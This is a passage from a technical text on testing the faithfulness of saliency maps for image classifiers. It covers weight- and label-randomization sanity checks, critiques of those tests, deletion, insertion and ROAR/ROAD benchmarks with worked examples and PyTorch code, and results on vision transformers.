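In one study, 65 graduate students rated on a five-point scale how strongly they agreed that a map justified trusting the classification. The average rating was 2.02 for ordinary networks, 3.08 for adversarially trained ones, and 3.14 with the blur. The images came from CIFAR-10 and a dataset of clothing pictures, on which the ordinary networks were about ten percentage points more accurate. The participants placed more trust in the less accurate networks, which is a good reason not to treat such ratings as evidence of faithfulness.

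Each map from a retrained network takes a single backward pass, so the extra computation happens during training. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, searching for harmful changes added 40 backward passes to every training batch. Retraining can be worthwhile for someone who is still designing a classifier and wants it to resist attacks anyway. It cannot provide a baseline for an existing classifier. If a study uses a retrained network, every method in the comparison has to explain that same network.

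## Testing whether a map depends on the model and the class

A map that explains a classifier should change when the classifier changes. Adebayo and colleagues built checks for this by adapting randomization tests from statistics, which compare a real experiment with one where some component has been randomized. They randomized either the network's weights or its training labels. If a method still returns much the same map, it cannot help with tasks that depend on what the network learned, such as tracing the cause of a mistake.

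### Four procedures

Every test computes a map, makes one change, computes a new map of the same image and measures how alike the two are. The possible changes are:

- Top-down weight randomization: give the output layer new random weights, then the layer below it as well, and continue until no trained weights remain.
- Single-layer randomization: give one layer random weights and keep the trained weights everywhere else.
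- Label randomization: shuffle the training labels and train a second network of the same design on them.
- Class swap: keep the network as it is and explain a different class.

Adebayo and colleagues used the weight and label tests. The class swap comes from other work, including the experiments of Nie and colleagues.

The test's result can depend on which random weights are drawn. In the three-unit network, randomizing the output layer could produce the second class's weights, which would leave the scaled guided map unchanged, or the third class's weights, which would change it. The test is therefore worth repeating with several draws.

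The top-down test is a short loop in PyTorch:

```
import copy
from scipy.stats import spearmanr

def reset(m):
    if hasattr(m, "reset_parameters"):
        m.reset_parameters()

def top_down(model, x, c, explain, layers):
    first = explain(model, x, c).ravel()
    net = copy.deepcopy(model)
    scores = []
    for name in layers:
        net.get_submodule(name).apply(reset)
        new = explain(net, x, c).ravel()
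        scores.append(spearmanr(first, new)[0])
    return scores
```

Here `explain` returns a signed map as a NumPy array, and `layers` lists the layer names from the output to the input. Moving the `deepcopy` line inside the loop gives the single-layer test. The class `c` has to stay fixed because a randomized network usually predicts a different class, and explaining that class would change both the weights and the class in the same test.

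The reset can miss some parameters. For example, `reset_parameters` does not reset the input weights in PyTorch's standard attention module, so a vision transformer could keep many of its trained weights without any error message. Comparing the parameters before and after each step shows whether any were missed.

Label randomization takes the most computation because it needs a second training run. Adebayo and colleagues trained each network on shuffled labels until its training accuracy exceeded 95%. The network can reach that accuracy only by memorising the images, and its accuracy on new images stays at chance. A useful control is a third network, trained on the correct labels from a different random start. Its maps will also differ somewhat from the original network's, and only a change larger than this difference can be attributed to the labels.

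### Measuring how alike two maps are

Adebayo and colleagues used four measures of similarity. Two were rank correlations, one on the signed map and one on its absolute values. The third was structural similarity, and the fourth was a correlation between histograms of edge directions in cells of 16 by 16 pixels. To see what a score near zero means, they compared the plain gradients of 50 ImageNet images with Gaussian noise. All four measures averaged within 0.002 of zero.

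Using signed or absolute values can change the test result, especially for methods that multiply the gradient by the image. For example, if an image of ten pixels, eight black (zero) and two white, is multiplied by two unrelated random gradients, both products are zero at the black pixels. With absolute values, the two white pixels rank highest in both maps, and the rank correlation is at least 0.97. With signed values, each white pixel can rank above or below the black ones, and the correlation is zero on average.

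In a similar experiment, Adebayo and colleagues multiplied a fixed image by random vectors and found that the image's structure dominated the product, particularly when much of the image was zero. The same would happen to a SmoothGrad map multiplied by the image. The test should therefore use the map in the form people will use, with the same treatment of signs.

### Results with random weights

The main experiment used an Inception v3 trained on ImageNet. Adebayo and colleagues randomized it in 17 steps, replacing the filter weights, biases and normalisation variables of one block at a time. They also tested a small convolutional network and a fully connected one, each on MNIST and on Fashion MNIST, a dataset of small clothing pictures. The findings were the same when they drew the new weights from a uniform distribution instead of a truncated Gaussian.

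The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed as random weights replaced the network's trained ones. The 2018 paper reports that Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM "show no change regardless of model degradation". Randomizing single layers gave similar results. Integrated gradients fell between these two groups. Its maps still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks were randomized, and the correlation with the original map stayed high for absolute values, but the signed correlation dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

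SmoothGrad should respond to the weights too, since it only averages plain gradients. However, averaging also removes noise, which affects the score.

Adebayo and colleagues also tested a medical model, an Inception v4 network that estimates a child's age from an X-ray of the skeleton. They computed one guided backpropagation map with the network's trained weights and another with all its weights randomized, and the two were almost impossible to tell apart. Both looked like crisp drawings of bones, so a doctor could not tell from either map whether the network had learned anything.

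In the November 2020 version of their paper, Adebayo and colleagues corrected a bug in the guided backpropagation experiments and stated that their conclusions still stood. The phrase "no change" dates from before the correction, and independent experiments support a weaker version of it. Nie and colleagues found that randomizing the first layer of VGG-16 blurred the guided map, so the map does respond to some weights. In their own top-down tests, Binder and colleagues again found that guided backpropagation did poorly compared with the plain gradient, the gradient multiplied by the image, and integrated gradients. It seems safe to say that guided maps respond too little to the later layers, but not that they ignore the network altogether.

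### Results with shuffled labels

In the label test, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and the Grad-CAM maps became more disconnected. The guided maps also changed visibly. However, on a picture of a zero, the guided map from the network trained on shuffled labels still showed positive importance for most of the digit, and a viewer could easily have accepted it as an explanation.

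The random-label test is weaker evidence against guided backpropagation than it may seem. A network that memorises MNIST images under random labels still has to tell the images apart, and it can only use the pixels of the digits to do so, because the background is nearly always black. Marking the digit may therefore be correct both for this network and for one trained on the true labels. Adebayo and colleagues ran the test only on MNIST and Fashion MNIST, where each picture contains one object on an empty background, so any map had little else to mark.

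### The edge detector as a comparison

An edge detector gets the worst possible result on all four tests because none of the tested changes affects its output. Including one in an experiment shows how a completely insensitive method scores on the chosen measure. Adebayo and colleagues compared several maps with an edge detector's output and found that those from guided backpropagation and its variants were the most similar to it. Multiplying a photograph by the edge detector's output produced pictures strikingly similar to some of the attribution maps.

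They also analysed why edges show up at all, using a network with a single 3 by 3 filter, a ReLU at each position and a sum over all positions. A one-dimensional version is enough to see the reason. Let the filter subtract each pixel's left neighbour from its right neighbour:

S(x) = Σᵢ ReLU(xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ₋₁)

For the picture (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1), only the two units next to the jump are on. The plain gradient is (0, −1, −1, 1, 1, 0), which is zero except around the jump. In any such network, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby ReLUs are on. In a uniform region, the same pattern of units is on throughout, so the gradient is constant, and it changes where the picture changes.

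The network in this example was not trained, so a sharp outline in a map does not show that a network has learned about the object. But the gradient is also exactly right, and the map looks like the output of an edge detector because the network is an edge detector. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, describes guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM as "essentially edge detectors", but a resemblance is not enough to support that claim. The randomization tests are better evidence because they change the network while leaving the edges in the picture unchanged.

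### The choice of task

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that guided backpropagation may have failed the sanity checks because of the images used. If a photograph contains a single centred object, an accurate map of the trained network will mark that object. An untrained convolutional network may also respond mostly to the object, because the photograph contains little else. Accurate maps of the two networks would then look alike, and their similarity would not be evidence for or against the method.

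They express the argument as a causal graph. The task T determines both the trained network and the kind of image x that it sees, and they regard this as confounding the effect of the network on the map. Their remedy is to average over tasks:

Λ(x) = Σₜ (S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)) Pr(T = t | X = x)

Here S is the map, Mₜ is the network trained on task t, and M′ is the random network. The original test is the case where T includes only ordinary tasks.

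The formal part of this argument is flawed. In its graph, the suspect path runs from the task to the map only through the image. Both networks in the test explain the same image, so that path is already closed. The remaining problem is generalising from too few tasks, which is a serious objection even without confounding.

Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which the correct map is known and a random network is unlikely to match it. In the simplest, they deleted the bottom half of some MNIST digits and trained a network to detect the deletion. For an intact digit, the trained network's guided map clearly differed from the random network's. In another task, they added a rectangle or an empty circle to some digits, then trained one network to name the digit and another to identify the addition. Each network reached 99% accuracy. Their guided maps, like their plain gradients, marked different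 objects in the same picture.

The most realistic task used pairs of small ImageNet photographs placed side by side. The label depended only on one photograph, which came from one of five classes such as espresso and banana. The other photograph came from one of five different classes, such as baboon and payphone. After fine-tuning on these pairs, an 18-layer ResNet was about 77% accurate. Its maps marked only the photograph that determined the label, while maps from a random network and from the same ResNet before fine-tuning covered both photographs.

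These experiments refute the claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the model, but they do not show that it is sensitive to the class. The baboon was irrelevant whichever label was correct, so the network could learn to suppress baboons in its convolutional layers, before distinguishing espresso from banana. Guided backpropagation maps are known to reflect such filtering. A harder test would put an espresso and a banana in the same image and produce a map for each class. The evidence is also limited to example maps judged by eye.

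Averaging over tasks makes the test much easier to pass. A method passes if its map changes for even one plausible task, provided that differences from other tasks do not cancel that change. Yona and Greenfeld accept this and conclude that the condition may be too weak to separate existing methods. They see no reason to prefer either the plain gradient or guided backpropagation based on these tests, since both pass, and suggest using constructed tasks to compare methods for a particular purpose.

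### Noisy maps and unchanged features

Binder and colleagues started from a conflict between randomization tests and occlusion tests. Guided backpropagation did worse than the plain gradient and integrated gradients when the researchers randomized the network, but clearly better when they covered the regions that a map ranked highest and recorded how the prediction changed. Several versions of LRP showed the same pattern. The researchers tested ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0 and averaged the results over 1,000 ImageNet images.

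Part of the explanation lies in how structural similarity works. For two maps A and B, it combines their means μ, variances σ² and covariance σ_AB within small patches:

SSIM = [(2μ_A μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁)] × [(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)]

C₁ and C₂ are small constants. If both variances are 0.04, C₂ is 0.0009 and the covariance is 0.02, the right-hand factor is about 0.51. It falls to about 0.01 if the maps are unrelated, because the covariance is then zero. Binder and colleagues prove that, with the patch means fixed and negative covariances excluded, zero covariance gives the lowest expected score. A low score counts as success in a randomization test, so pure noise has the best expected result.

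In their calibration, Adebayo and colleagues found an average structural similarity of 0.00023 between two independent masks of Gaussian noise. A method that ignored both the image and the network and returned fresh noise each time would therefore pass the weight randomization test almost perfectly. Plain gradients of deep networks resemble noise, which helps them in this test. SmoothGrad averages some of the noise away, so it gets less of this advantage. If a SmoothGrad map changes less than a plain gradient when the weights are randomized, that alone does not make it less faithful.

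Sampling error can also make SmoothGrad look more sensitive to the network's weights than it is. Suppose two maps of the unchanged network, computed with independent noise, have a correlation of 0.6. If the correlation between the unchanged and randomized networks' maps is 0.1, the new weights account for a drop from 0.6 to 0.1, not from 1. Using the same noise samples for both networks also reduces this problem.

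The rest of the explanation is that randomizing the upper layers leaves much of the network unchanged. If the lower layers don't respond to a pixel, a faithful map leaves it dark, even when the upper layers are randomized or the map is for a different class. Binder and colleagues kept VGG-16 intact up to layer 12 and randomized everything above. Across five random draws, their LRP maps still marked faces, hats, the outline of a fish and a golf ball, but not grass or the surface of a lake.

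Large activations also tend to survive randomization, because a channel that is strongly active in the trained part of the network will probably still contribute strongly to the output through random weights. Skip connections add to the effect, because a residual block computes h + r(h) and randomizing r leaves h unchanged. Binder and colleagues randomized individual layers of a 34-layer ResNet and found that the logits before and after were often clearly correlated. Randomizing one of the last convolutional layers left the map for the correct class largely the same, as it should if the network has barely changed.

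This objection is weaker at the end of the top-down test, when every layer is random. The guided map of a convolutional network still shows the photograph at that point, as the image-recovery theorem predicts. Results for complete randomization are therefore the hardest to explain away in defense of guided backpropagation, and they are worth reporting on a separate line. For the earlier steps, plotting the correlation between old and new logits next to the similarity of the maps would show whether the network had changed enough that the map should change too.

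### Swapping the class

The class swap avoids some of these problems because the weights stay the same. It works best on a photograph with two objects, where the map should move from one to the other. If both classes are dog breeds and the photograph shows only one dog, similar maps may be correct, since the evidence for either breed is on the same animal.

Taking absolute values can also make this test misleading. In a network with only two classes, the probabilities add up to one, so the gradient of one is the negative of the gradient of the other. Their absolute values are identical, so even a perfectly accurate gradient would appear not to depend on the class. Keeping the signs and explaining logits instead of probabilities avoids this artificial match.

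Guided backpropagation does badly on these tests. As noted earlier, its maps for different classes are nearly identical. Khakzar and colleagues found that passing back only positive signals also makes a map that barely changes when the model's weights are randomized. They compared several methods' maps for different classes, and only Grad-CAM, the one method that did not combine signals in this way, produced a map that followed the class.

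Evidence on whether the plain gradient's maps depend on the class is mixed. *There and Back Again* (2020), a study of methods that use the backward pass, cites earlier work in which the plain gradient, deconvolution and guided backpropagation all tended to produce maps insensitive to the class. Nie and colleagues measured large distances between the plain gradient's maps for different classes, but noise would also produce large distances. A random network is therefore a useful control, because comparing its maps for two classes shows how much they differ without any learning.

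### Object detectors and vision transformers

An object detector draws a box around each object and names its class, and both decisions might need explaining. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extends the weight and label tests to such networks and reports that explanations of one detector, EfficientDet-D0, were of high quality and passed. This does not overturn the findings on classifiers, but each test result applies to a particular combination of method and network, so a study that uses guided backpropagation on a new network design should rerun the tests. The same paper lists the plain gradient among the methods that failed the original tests, although Adebayo and colleagues reported that it passed.

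*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the top-down test to maps from its own vision transformer, HiT. Randomizing the final classification layer brought both the rank correlation and the ordinary correlation between the old and new maps below 0.5, and randomizing further layers made little more difference. The drop at the first step is encouraging, because guided backpropagation maps tend to change least at that step. The plateau is harder to interpret, since noise would also keep the correlations low.

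### What a pass and a fail allow one to conclude

Failing the test makes a method unsuitable for particular tasks. Adebayo and colleagues describe this using invariances, which are changes to a model or its data that leave the map unchanged. Every method has some, and they matter only if the task depends on what changed. A map that stays the same when the top layers are randomized cannot show how those layers reach a decision, though it might still show which parts of the image the early layers pass on. If only the upper layers were randomized, one should check that the outputs changed and that a faithful map would have had to change too before concluding that a method fails.

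Passing a randomization test is much less informative than failing one. Sarpong and Commey describe the tests as necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass both and still be uninformative for the tasks people want to use it for. Random noise is the extreme case, because it would pass both tests while explaining nothing about the network. A pass therefore removes one reason to reject SmoothGrad or the plain gradient, but it doesn't show that the network used the pixels they mark. Researchers also can't rank the methods that pass by how much their maps change, because noise alone improves a map's score.

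## Measuring faithfulness by removing pixels and by known answers

A map that changes with the weights and the class can still mark the wrong pixels. Pixel-removal tests check the marked pixels more directly. If the classifier relies on those pixels, removing them should lower its score more than removing others would. Known-answer tests use pictures built so that the experimenter knows in advance which region matters.

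### Deletion and insertion curves

*RISE* (2018) introduced two common scores, deletion and insertion, along with an attribution method based on randomly masked copies of the image. Deletion removes pixels from most to least important and records the class probability after each step. The score is the area under the resulting curve, so lower is better. Insertion starts from an uninformative image and adds the original pixels in the same order, so higher is better.

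Suppose a deletion test gives these probabilities:

| Pixels removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the map's order | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |
| In random order | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 |

The region under each quarter of the curve is a trapezoid, so its area is its width times the average height of its two ends. The map's order gives 0.25 × (0.7 + 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.05) = 0.34, and the random order gives 0.54. The random order is a necessary reference because a classifier that loses confidence easily gives a small area for any map.

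The calculation takes a few lines in PyTorch:

```
@torch.no_grad()
def deletion_area(model, x, c, s, fill, steps=20):
    order = s.flatten().argsort(descending=True)
    z, f = x.flatten(2).clone(), fill.flatten(2)
    prob = lambda: model(z.view_as(x)).softmax(1)[0, c]
    p = [prob()]
    for part in order.chunk(steps):
        z[..., part] = f[..., part]
        p.append(prob())
    return torch.trapezoid(torch.stack(p)) / steps
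```

Here `s` is the unclipped map with one value per pixel, and `fill` is an image of the same shape as `x` that supplies the replacement values. Swapping `x` and `fill` in the call gives the insertion score. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) describes the usual choices for `fill`, which are black or an average colour for deletion and a blurred copy of the photograph as the starting point for insertion.

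Deletion and insertion can rank the same methods differently. According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), deletion tends to favour sharp maps, while insertion favours spread-out maps because they add relevant secondary details sooner. The paper recommends deletion because the images it produces stay close to the original. This is true only early in the curve, and the score is the area under the whole curve, which also covers images with almost nothing left.

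The ImageNet results in *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) show this conflict. RISE, whose maps are diffuse, had the best insertion score at 0.50, compared with 0.34 for SmoothGrad and 0.27 for integrated gradients. But its deletion score of 0.044 was worse than SmoothGrad's 0.033 and integrated gradients' 0.029. SmoothGrad beat integrated gradients on insertion but did worse on deletion. Most differences between methods were smaller than the standard deviations across images, about 0.25 for insertion and 0.05 for deletion.

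Some newer methods optimise these scores directly. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, divide the image into 64 regions and search for an order of adding them that restores the class probability as quickly as possible. The standard greedy search adds whichever region helps most at each step and takes about 4,000 forward passes per image. Starting the search from a better set of regions raised the insertion score on ResNet-101 from 0.841 to 0.848, but worsened the deletion score from 0.130 to 0.142. We should expect a method that searches for a high insertion score to beat SmoothGrad on insertion, so a fair test of faithfulness needs another measure as well. The paper's listed baselines include the plain gradient but neither SmoothGrad nor guided backpropagation.

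### Average drop and increase in confidence

Average drop and increase in confidence use the map as a mask instead of a ranking. The map is first scaled to run from 0 to 1, then multiplied with the image, so that unimportant pixels become dark. If pᵢ is the class probability for the i-th of N original images and qᵢ the probability for its masked version, then:

- Average drop: (100/N) Σᵢ max(0, pᵢ − qᵢ) / pᵢ
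- Increase in confidence: the percentage of images with qᵢ > pᵢ

For example, suppose masking changes the class probability for three images from 0.8 to 0.6, from 0.5 to 0.55 and from 0.4 to 0.1. The drops are 25%, 0% and 75%, so the average drop is 33%. The probability rose for one of the three images, so the increase in confidence is also 33%. A good map should have a low average drop and a high increase in confidence.

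A map that gives every pixel a value of 1 leaves the image unchanged and gets a perfect average drop of zero. Average drop therefore favours maps that cover much of the picture. This disadvantages SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation, because without clipping most of the mask is usually nearly black. Taking the square root of every value would brighten the mask and change the average drop, but the pixel ranking, and hence the deletion score, would stay the same. A low average drop may reflect the map's scaling more than which pixels it ranks highest.

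### Why removing pixels can mislead

A photograph with half its pixels blacked out is unlike anything in the training data. If the class probability falls, it may be because the missing pixels contained useful evidence, or only because the image is so unusual.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. A trained ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new ResNet-50 trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed for classification was therefore still in the photographs, but the original network could not use it.

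The replacement value matters too. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tested seven attribution methods on a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They compared several ways of removing a patch, including an extreme black value far outside the normal range and attention masking, which excludes the patch from the transformer's computations. The deletion areas for some of the methods were:

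| Ranking | Black | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.417 |

Gradient attention rollout combines attention weights with gradients, and HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM. With black patches, all four scores are nearly the same, and HiResCAM looks slightly worse than the random order. With attention masking, every method clearly beats the random order. The scores with black patches are close to one third, the average that a three-class model would give if its output no longer depended on the scan. The first few black patches may have disrupted the model so much that the order of the rest hardly mattered.

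Attention masking avoids this problem, but it works only for transformers, and these results come from one model with an accuracy of 57%. Poolpol and colleagues did not test guided backpropagation or SmoothGrad. They did find that averaging Grad-CAM's maps over all the classes raised its deletion area under attention masking from 0.336 to 0.475, much closer to the area for a random order. Guided backpropagation would probably have a similar disadvantage, because its maps barely depend on the class.

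### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", to separate lost information from unfamiliar images. It has four steps:

1. Compute a map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked fraction of pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the modified training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the modified test images.

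Lower accuracy means a better pixel ranking. The new network has seen images with pixels removed during training, so it should no longer make errors just because the images look unusual.

They removed 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels on ImageNet, Food-101 and Birdsnap, a dataset of bird species. They also ran the opposite test, which keeps the highest-ranked pixels and removes the rest. In total, this required 540 modified datasets with five training runs each, or 2,700 ResNet-50 networks. The noise-averaging methods used 15 noisy copies per image. The accuracies, in per cent, include two controls that use nothing from the network:

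| Ranking | Birdsnap, 10% removed | Birdsnap, 90% removed | Food-101, 10% removed | Food-101, 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 60.11 | 38.12 | 80.66 | 68.37 |
| Edge detector | 59.73 | 44.33 | 81.17 | 69.58 |
| Plain gradient | 62.12 | 56.08 | 83.79 | 78.36 |
| Guided backpropagation | 58.47 | 59.76 | 80.06 | 75.69 |
| SmoothGrad | 65.44 | 65.02 | 83.97 | 83.14 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 42.88 | 12.40 | 79.29 | 8.34 |
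| VarGrad | 41.71 | 9.23 | 79.55 | 15.69 |

With no pixels removed, accuracy was 66.65% on Birdsnap and 84.54% on Food-101. The pattern was similar on ImageNet, where accuracy at 90% removal was 63.53% for the random ranking, 70.38% for guided backpropagation, 11.09% for SmoothGrad-Squared and 10.41% for VarGrad.

Hooker and colleagues conclude that the plain gradient, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients are no better than random, and that SmoothGrad is often worse than a single gradient. They say the first three methods did worse than random at every level of removal, but their table shows that guided backpropagation slightly beat the random ranking on all three datasets when 10% of the pixels were removed. The top of its ranking therefore seems more useful than its results at 90% removal suggest.

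### How much of the result comes from the sign

Removing the 90% of pixels that SmoothGrad ranked highest lowered Birdsnap accuracy by less than two points, while removing a random 90% lowered it by more than 28. A ranking with no useful information should lower accuracy about as much as a random one, so SmoothGrad must have ranked some very informative pixels in the bottom 10%.

This is probably because this version ranks signed values. Pixels with large negative gradients come last, although a small change to them affects the score as strongly as the same change to pixels with large positive gradients. The opposite test supports this explanation. On Birdsnap, keeping only SmoothGrad's highest-ranked 10% of pixels gave 64.64% accuracy and keeping only the lowest-ranked 10% gave 65.02%, compared with about 38% for a random 10%. Both ends of the signed ranking therefore contain much more information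 than a random set of pixels.

Hooker and colleagues also squared the single maps, which ranks the pixels in the same order as taking absolute values. The squared maps did slightly better than random, and guided backpropagation improved by 8.43 percentage points at 90% removal. They describe this experiment only for single maps, so their poor result for SmoothGrad applies to the signed version and is not evidence against a SmoothGrad baseline that takes absolute values before ranking the pixels.

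Squaring a single map helped much less, so discarding the sign does not explain the whole advantage of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. These two methods also seemed to remove whole objects, while the others removed scattered pixels. Their advantage disappears in the opposite test, which keeps the top-ranked pixels. On Birdsnap, keeping the top 10% gave 55.32% for SmoothGrad-Squared and 55.03% for VarGrad, about nine points below signed SmoothGrad.

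### Which model the retrained network tests

A retrained network differs from the network that the map explains. *GANMEX* (2020) argues that ROAR therefore indicates more about how well a method finds the important features of a dataset than about how well it explains a particular model.

Hooker and colleagues accept that the retrained network differs from the original, but argue that if accuracy falls after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network. If accuracy does not fall, either the pixels were uninformative or other pixels contained the same information. They test this on artificial data with 16 inputs, of which only four carry information about the label. Without retraining, a linear model loses accuracy quickly even under the worst possible ranking, which puts the 12 uninformative inputs first in line for removal. With retraining, accuracy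 stays the same until those 12 inputs, 75% of the total, have been removed and the informative ones start to be removed.

They treat the early fall without retraining as an error of the test. It may instead show that the original model really used those inputs. All 16 inputs share a source of noise, so a linear model can use an uninformative input to cancel the noise in an informative one. Three inputs are enough to show this:

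x₁ = 0.2z + η, x₂ = 0.1z + η, x₃ = η

The label is positive if z is positive, and z and η are independent Gaussian variables with mean zero and standard deviation 1. If each input also has its own tiny amount of noise, a least-squares model will rely almost entirely on x₁ − x₃, which is 0.2z. Replacing x₃ with its average value of zero leaves 0.2z + η, and accuracy falls from nearly 100% to about 56%. A retrained model can switch to x₁ − x₂, which is 0.1z, and recover nearly all the lost accuracy.

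ROAR would therefore rate x₃ as unimportant, although the original model cannot work without it. Deletion without retraining correctly rates x₃ as important. In photographs, however, deleting pixels also makes the image unfamiliar to the model, and it is hard to separate this effect from the loss of information, so neither test can replace the other. The occlusion test by Binder and colleagues, in which guided backpropagation beat the plain gradient, did not retrain the network, so its results can differ from ROAR's without either being wrong.

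### Compact masks and visible masks

The shape of the removed area also affects ROAR. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) compared two random rankings on CUB-200, another dataset of bird species, with one removing scattered pixels and the other a single rectangle. With half of the image removed, accuracy was 70.99% for the scattered pixels and 28.15% for the rectangle. With 90% removed, it was 61.95% and 5.33%.

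Removing a random rectangle from each image gets an excellent ROAR score, even though the rectangle contains no information about any classifier. Scattered missing pixels are easy to fill in from their neighbours, while a large gap can hide an entire object, such as a bird. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad remove compact areas, so this effect probably explains part of their lead over scattered random pixels. Comparing them with random rectangles of the same size would show how much of that lead remains.

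Song and colleagues then blurred existing maps, either with a Gaussian filter or by replacing each value with the largest value in a 3 by 3 neighbourhood. Neither operation uses the image or the classifier. Across three datasets, nine kinds of map and three levels of removal, the Gaussian filter improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and the neighbourhood filter in 74. Before any blurring, the smoothness of a mask accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in accuracy between methods. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found a similar effect on CIFAR-10, where smoothing its own method's maps made them perform as well as Grad-CAM's on ROAR. In the same experiment, with guided backpropagation, accuracy did not fall until 70% of the pixels had been removed.

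Song and colleagues' theoretical argument uses the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory which implies that changing a map without using the classifier cannot add information about the classifier. They give an example with two random binary pixels, where the label equals the first pixel. One model's map ranks the first pixel highest and another model's map ranks the second highest, so each map shows which model it came from. If both maps are replaced with one that always ranks the first pixel highest, the new map contains no information about the model. But its ROAR score is better on average, because ROAR now always removes the pixel that determines the label.

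This shows that a better ROAR score does not prove that a map is more informative about the model. Some improvements from such processing may still be real. For example, taking absolute values adds no information but corrects a ranking that puts strong negative gradients last. Blurring might similarly average away some of the noise in a gradient. The random rectangle is stronger evidence of bias because it has no information to recover.

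A retrained network can also learn from the mask itself. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) give the example of a classifier that must decide whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map marks the object, and removing the marked pixels leaves a blank area on the same side. The retrained network can use the position of this area to classify the image, so its accuracy stays high and the good map gets a bad score.

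They describe this with mutual information I, the amount that one variable reveals about another. If x′ is the modified image, C the class and M the mask, then:

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

The left side determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which the test is meant to measure. The second is the information in the shape of the mask, and the third corrects for it if the modified image does not reveal the mask. In the left-or-right example, the remaining pixels contain no information about the class and the mask contains one bit. A visible blank area reveals the mask completely, so the correction is zero and the whole bit is included in the result.

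Their alternative, ROAD ("remove and debias"), uses noisy linear imputation to fill the removed area so that its shape is hard to detect. They report that the ranking of methods then changes less when the least important pixels are removed first instead of the most important. ROAD also makes retraining unnecessary without significantly changing the results, which cuts computation by up to 99%. It therefore tests the original network, although on images with artificial content. ROAD still favors compact masks. When Song and colleagues repeated their experiment with it, Gaussian blurring improved the score in 78 of 81 comparisons.

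### Results on newer networks

The removal experiments with ROAR used convolutional networks. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 attribution methods on ResNet-50 and seven newer networks, most of them transformers. The 13 methods included SmoothGrad and VarGrad but not guided backpropagation. The methods' rankings on different networks had an average correlation of only 0.35, so a high ranking on ResNet-50 is weak evidence that a method will do well on a transformer.

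Their main measure of faithfulness, faithfulness correlation, did not distinguish between the methods. It alters random sets of pixels and correlates the total importance of each set with the change in the output. The average scores ranged only from −0.072 to 0.085, with no statistical evidence of a difference between methods (p = 0.57). This is probably because of the settings. Each set contained 224 pixels, less than half a per cent of the image, and there were only 20 sets per image. Correlations calculated from 20 pairs of unrelated numbers have a standard deviation of about 0.23, almost exactly the spread they found across images.

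A second measure, the faithfulness estimate, removes pixels 448 at a time and again compares their importance with the change in the output. SmoothGrad scored 0.107 on ResNet-50 but −0.328 on the transformer MaxViT-S. After correction for multiple tests, the differences between methods narrowly missed statistical significance. The benchmark therefore does not clearly show whether SmoothGrad is more faithful than other methods.

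SmoothGrad did better at locating objects, with the best average rank on the pointing game, which checks whether the highest-ranked pixel falls inside a box around the object. This test is easy because the boxes are so large that a random pixel succeeds about 60% of the time. The reported sample size is also doubtful. Nishankar and colleagues say they used 1,000 images, but for five of the networks, 53 of the 55 two-decimal scores end in an even digit, such as 0.88 and 0.92. That pattern would be expected with 50 images, where each image changes the score by 0.02, but with 1,000 images about half the scores would end in an odd digit.

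A stricter measure gives the share of a map's total importance that falls inside the exact outline of the object. A uniform map would score 0.18:

| Network | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | VarGrad | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Swin-B | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.27 |

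SmoothGrad beat the plain gradient on six of the eight networks. VarGrad matched or beat SmoothGrad on all eight, but it uses squared values, which give extra weight to the highest pixels. Squaring a finished SmoothGrad map might also raise SmoothGrad's share, without changing how the pixels rank.

VarGrad was also much less stable on some transformers. Small perturbations of the image changed its output by an average of 0.607 on ResNet-50 and 73.5 on Swin-B, where a few images with extreme values seem to dominate the average. SmoothGrad stayed between 0.242 and 0.699 on all eight networks. The timing results are less useful. They show SmoothGrad running faster than a single plain gradient, which is implausible because SmoothGrad computes many gradients.

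These networks may use the background as well as the object, as with the butterfly on its leaf, so even the object's exact outline is not a known answer.

### Pictures with a known answer

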